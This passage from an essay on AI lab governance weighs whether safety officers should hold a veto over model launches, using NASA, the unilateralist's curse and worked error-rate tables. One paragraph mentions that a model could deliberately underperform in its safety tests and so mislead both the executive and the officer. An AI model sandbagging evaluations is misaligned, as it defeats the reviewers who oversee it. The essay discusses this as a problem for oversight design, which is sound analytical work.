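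The safety panel's 2025 report listed four principles for technical authority, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The first was independence from cost and schedule pressure, followed by consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel worried that staff losses and changes of leadership would weaken NASA's oversight.

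### How a model launch differs

Because a space launch has a date, a crew and a known vehicle, O'Connor and Scolese could separate the risk of losing Discovery from the risk of losing its astronauts, and object to one while accepting the other. Staff reviewing an AI model often can't separate its risks this way, because the harm may be spread over millions of users or come months later from someone who finds a use that no tester tried.

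NASA can also ask its astronauts whether they accept the risk, but an AI company cannot ask everyone who might be hurt by a cyberattack or an engineered disease, many of whom will never have used the model.

Discovery landed a month after the no-go votes, but a warning about a model could remain untested for a year. By then the company may have released several successors, and investigators may struggle to tell which model contributed to the harm. However, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, while NASA could not have called Discovery back once its boosters were lit. A lab that borrowed NASA's joint statement would therefore have good reason to add a date after release for reopening the dispute.

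## Whether safety reviewers should hold a veto

The NASA officials who voted against Discovery's launch could escalate the decision to the Administrator but could not stop the flight. A research review board can stop a study even if the head of the hospital wants it to start. Most AI labs give their safety reviewers less power than either. The case for giving them more depends on how often reviewers and executives would be wrong, and on how serious their mistakes would be.

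### The case for executive discretion

Directors, journalists and courts know whom to question after a bad launch if one executive made the decision. If a launch needs two signatures, each signatory may assume that the other has read the evidence more carefully, and each can blame the other later. The argument for a single decision-maker is weaker when the company doesn't disclose who decided. OpenAI, for example, has not named the person who approved Astra.

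An executive is also better placed to weigh benefits. A reviewer who approves a dangerous model may be criticized for years, while the people a blocked model would have helped will never know to complain. Even a conscientious reviewer therefore has reason to refuse too often, and people can die as a result. Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but also recalls a father who died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in browsers helps the people who repair them as well as the people who attack them.

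Most emergencies with AI models call for withdrawing a model or closing accounts, which a veto over launches does not prevent. But a veto can delay a remedy that is itself a launch. Suppose attackers find a jailbreak in a public model, and engineers have a repaired version ready that is also slightly more capable. A reviewer who insists on two weeks of tests leaves the faulty version in use for those two weeks. OpenAI's bar on a "filibuster" by its advisers avoids this delay. A company could also exempt urgent repairs from the veto.

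Finally, a few people with vetoes could block many good launches even if they all act in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group of well-meaning people who each estimate the value of an action, with an independent random error. Suppose a launch's true value is positive and equals one standard deviation of those errors (a measure of their typical size). A single reviewer would wrongly judge the launch harmful about 16% of the time. If five reviewers each held a veto, at least one would block it about 58% of the time. This counts heavily against giving every reviewer a veto, but much less against giving one to a single officer.

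### The case for a safety veto

An executive who weighs a model's benefits is also weighing the company's revenue, and both leading labs acknowledge the pressure to move fast. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted the race to slow down. Amodei wrote the same month that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. If chief executives believe that competition pushes their companies to go faster than is wise, it makes sense to give someone less exposed to that pressure a veto that the executives cannot overrule.

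The threat of lawsuits only partly corrects this pressure. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but argues that liability is not enough because the incentives are misaligned, partly due to the size of the possible harm. A court cannot undo thousands of deaths, and a company might be unable to pay for the damage.

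Advice is a weak safeguard because an executive can often reject it without consequence. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Within days a public row had led Axon to pause the project, and nine members of the board had resigned. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists whether a board's decisions should be binding as one of the main choices a company has to make.

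A veto also changes how product teams behave before anyone uses it. A team that needs the safety officer's signature has reason to consult the officer months before the launch, when faults are easy to fix. Google's reviewers said their evaluation of Bard had been softened, but a team gains little from softening a report if the officer who wrote it still has to sign off on the launch.

A veto doesn't work if the launching team or its boss can dismiss the officer who holds it. Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) borrowed a solution from other industries. The staff who build a product manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argued that auditors independent of senior management could give directors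 a more accurate picture of the risks, but warned that management might still capture the auditors.

Internal auditors would be poorly suited to hold a veto because they would later have to audit their own decisions. But a lab could give its safety officer the protection auditors have by having the board appoint the officer, set the officer's pay and approve any dismissal. NASA protects its technical authorities in a similar way. The more secure the officer is, though, the more the lab needs a way to correct an unreasonable one.

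### Counting the mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, offer a simple way to compare these arrangements. People sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, and they examine how an organisation's structure affects the total number of these mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any of several people can approve it alone. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

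In a hypothetical lab, the chief executive, acting alone, would approve 30% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. The safety officer would approve 20% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, 6% of unsafe models pass (0.30 × 0.20), as do 72% of safe ones (0.90 × 0.80).

Now suppose the executive can override the officer, and does so for half of the models that the executive favours and the officer refuses. The officer approves 20% of the unsafe models the executive favours, and the executive overrides the refusal for half of the other 80%, so 60% of them pass. Since the executive favours 30% of unsafe models, 18% of all unsafe models pass (0.30 × 0.60). The same calculation gives 81% for safe models (0.90 × 0.90).

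| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | 30% | 90% |
| Officer alone | 20% | 80% |
| Either can approve, independent mistakes | 44% | 98% |
| Both must approve, independent mistakes | 6% | 72% |
| As above, but the executive overrides half of the refusals | 18% | 81% |
| Both must approve, judgements overlap as far as possible | 20% | 80% |

Compared with leaving the decision to the executive, the officer's veto stops another 24 of every 100 unsafe models and another 18 of every 100 safe ones. Whether the veto is worth having depends on how common unsafe models are. If one model in ten is unsafe, it is worth having when releasing an unsafe model does at least 6.75 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If one in a hundred is unsafe, releasing an unsafe model must do about 74 times as much harm. Even the higher ratio is easy to believe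 for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it is much less obvious for a chatbot that flatters its users, so there is a good case for limiting a veto to severe harm.

Most of the officer's vetoes would also look wrong. If one model in ten is unsafe, about seven of every eight models that the executive favours and the officer refuses would be safe. An executive reviewing the officer's record would see a long list of false alarms, even if the few correct refusals justified the rest.

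The effect of an override depends on which refusals the executive overturns. If the executive overrides half of them at random, the results are exactly halfway between those of a full veto and no veto. If the executive could usually recognise the officer's mistakes, and overrode 80% of the refusals of safe models but only 20% of the refusals of unsafe ones, about 11% of unsafe models and 86% of safe ones would pass. Many people would prefer that to the full veto. Much of the dispute between executive discretion and a veto therefore depends on whether a chief executive under commercial pressure can tell a mistaken refusal from a sound one.

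### What the figures leave out

The best results in the table assume that the two people make independent mistakes, but they would usually read the same reports. If a model deliberately underperformed in its tests, as Astra could when researchers told it to, both would see the same misleading scores. In the extreme case, the executive approves every model that the officer approves. Requiring both signatures then gives the same result as letting the officer decide alone, and 20% of unsafe models pass instead of 6%.

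A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they have separate evidence. Amodei's September essay proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had committed to the idea and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Their role as described does not include blocking a launch, but an officer with a veto could use their findings.

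People also change their behaviour when the rules change. An executive who trusts the officer to catch mistakes may read the reports less closely. If the executive began approving 60% of unsafe models, the pair would let through 12% instead of 6%. An officer who expects an override may exaggerate the danger, and one who fears dismissal may approve a launch despite serious doubts. A product team may call its launch a test, as Microsoft's staff could have done in India.

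The calculation also treats every decision as immediate and final, but a refused model is usually resubmitted. A veto therefore costs the lab less than the table suggests, because refusing a safe model at first normally means losing weeks of sales rather than the whole product. The veto may also be more valuable, since engineers can repair an unsafe model before resubmitting it. But repeated submissions can wear reviewers down, and even if each review were independent, an unrepaired unsafe model would pass at least one of three reviews about 17% of the time.

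### Designs between advice and a veto

Requiring two officers to approve a launch is the closest of the intermediate designs to a full veto, and Anthropic's policy probably works this way for Risk Reports. This design works only if the default is no launch. A larger group can decide without unanimity, so that no single member has a veto. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, examine how much agreement a committee should require, given that stricter rules reject more good projects and that reviewing takes time. If the five reviewers in the earlier case needed two objections instead of one to block the beneficial launch, they would wrongly block it about 18% of the time instead of 58%.

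A company could instead let the chief executive override the officer, but only in a signed document that answers the objection. This keeps decisions fast and leaves one person accountable for them. It should also lead to better overrides, because a mistaken refusal is easier to answer in writing than a sound one. The company should send the document to the board before the launch, so that someone with some power over the executive reads it. However, having to give written reasons will not stop a determined executive, as the FDA's approval of eteplirsen showed.

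If only the board can override the officer, the executive has to persuade people who do not run the product. With the invented lab's figures and one unsafe model in ten, the officer would refuse a model that the executive wanted to launch in about 19 of every 100 cases. A lab that considered ten models a year would therefore send its board about two disputes, which is a manageable workload. But directors may own shares and usually depend on management for information, so they should hear from the officer directly. NASA's joint statement, which both sides must approve, would suit this purpose.

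A time-limited hold lets the officer delay a launch for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, after which the executive decides. The officer does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, and a mistaken hold delays the launch by only two weeks. But the executive can wait for the hold to expire. If engineers need three weeks to repair a filter, a two-week hold ends with the filter still broken. A hold is therefore more useful when it gives the board time to meet than when it is the officer's only power.

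Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for further AI research, a related measure that restricts internal use rather than release. Lotz reported that Amodei called the wait a small first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. The wait applies automatically, so no employee has to object or take the blame for the delay.

### When another lab launches anyway

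Each of these designs governs only one company, and the public may get a similar model from another. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose a launch would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the labs' errors in estimating its value. A single lab would wrongly judge the launch beneficial about 16% of the time. With four labs judging independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half. This can happen even if the labs are not greedy or biased, although commercial pressure would make it worse.

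A veto at one lab might achieve little. Suppose five labs with the invented lab's figures each build a comparable unsafe model and make independent mistakes. If every chief executive decides alone, there is an 83% chance that at least one lab releases its model. That chance falls only to 77% if one lab gives its safety officer a veto, and to 27% if all five do.

One lab's launch can also weaken the case for blocking a launch at another, because OpenAI and Anthropic both allow comparisons with rivals' models. Once the most optimistic lab has launched, the others have a better argument for following it.

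This is a strong argument against expecting too much from one lab's veto, but it does not make the veto useless. The calculation counts only whether anyone releases a model, so it treats one release as being as harmful as five. It also ignores that labs protect their models to different degrees, and that some publish the weights. A rival may also be months behind, which gives defenders time to repair their systems.

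Anthropic's founders also hoped that careful companies could lead others to follow their example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. A veto for safety officers could conceivably spread this way, though there is no evidence yet that one has. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the company's safety standards are still woefully inadequate.

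Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Labs could share their evidence before deciding. A lab could also ask why it is the only one that wants to launch, and demand better evidence before launching. In one version of the model, where launches are equally likely to be good or bad, a lab that is the only one able to launch should do so whenever it estimates the launch's value to be above zero. If any of four labs could launch, each should wait until its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Real labs would find this hard to apply, because a rival that has not launched may have an unfinished model rather than doubts about launching.

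The third approach is to accept a group's decision even when one disagrees. The drawback is that many advances came from people who ignored the prevailing view. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Even if acting alone does usually turn out well, that would be weak support for releasing a dangerous model's weights, because nobody could take them back.

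### The labs' case for shared rules

The leading labs have mainly responded to the competition problem by proposing standards that would bind every lab. In November 2025 OpenAI proposed that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race, and compared such standards to building and fire codes. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, also called for common measurements and incident reporting.

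Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which labs could loosen as safety methods improve, and a requirement that a lab demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI considers shared standards essential because more cautious companies would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also said it had paused training on its most capable models in September for safety and security reviews.

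The second principle would halt progress by default, at least until a lab had shown that its safeguards worked. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from reasoning at length. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

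Faisal points out that the proposal gives no figure for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement. Downes's short commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards first would constrain labs if someone enforced it. But under the current proposal, nobody could show that a lab had broken the rule, and each lab would still judge its own safeguards.

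Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In its proposal, Anthropic (2026) also said that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law. A government veto would apply to a company's rivals too, so refusing a launch would no longer mean losing the market to them.

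Voluntary agreement has worked before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming. AI companies have far more money at stake, and Amodei warned in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support.

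It also matters who sets a shared rule. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to take an action leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. It also leaves out nearly everyone the action would affect. A standard written by the frontier labs alone would leave out both groups. A legislature could represent more of these people, but only those in its own country. If every lab followed only its national law, the unilateralist's curse would reappear between countries, because the country most optimistic about a model would be the most likely to allow it.
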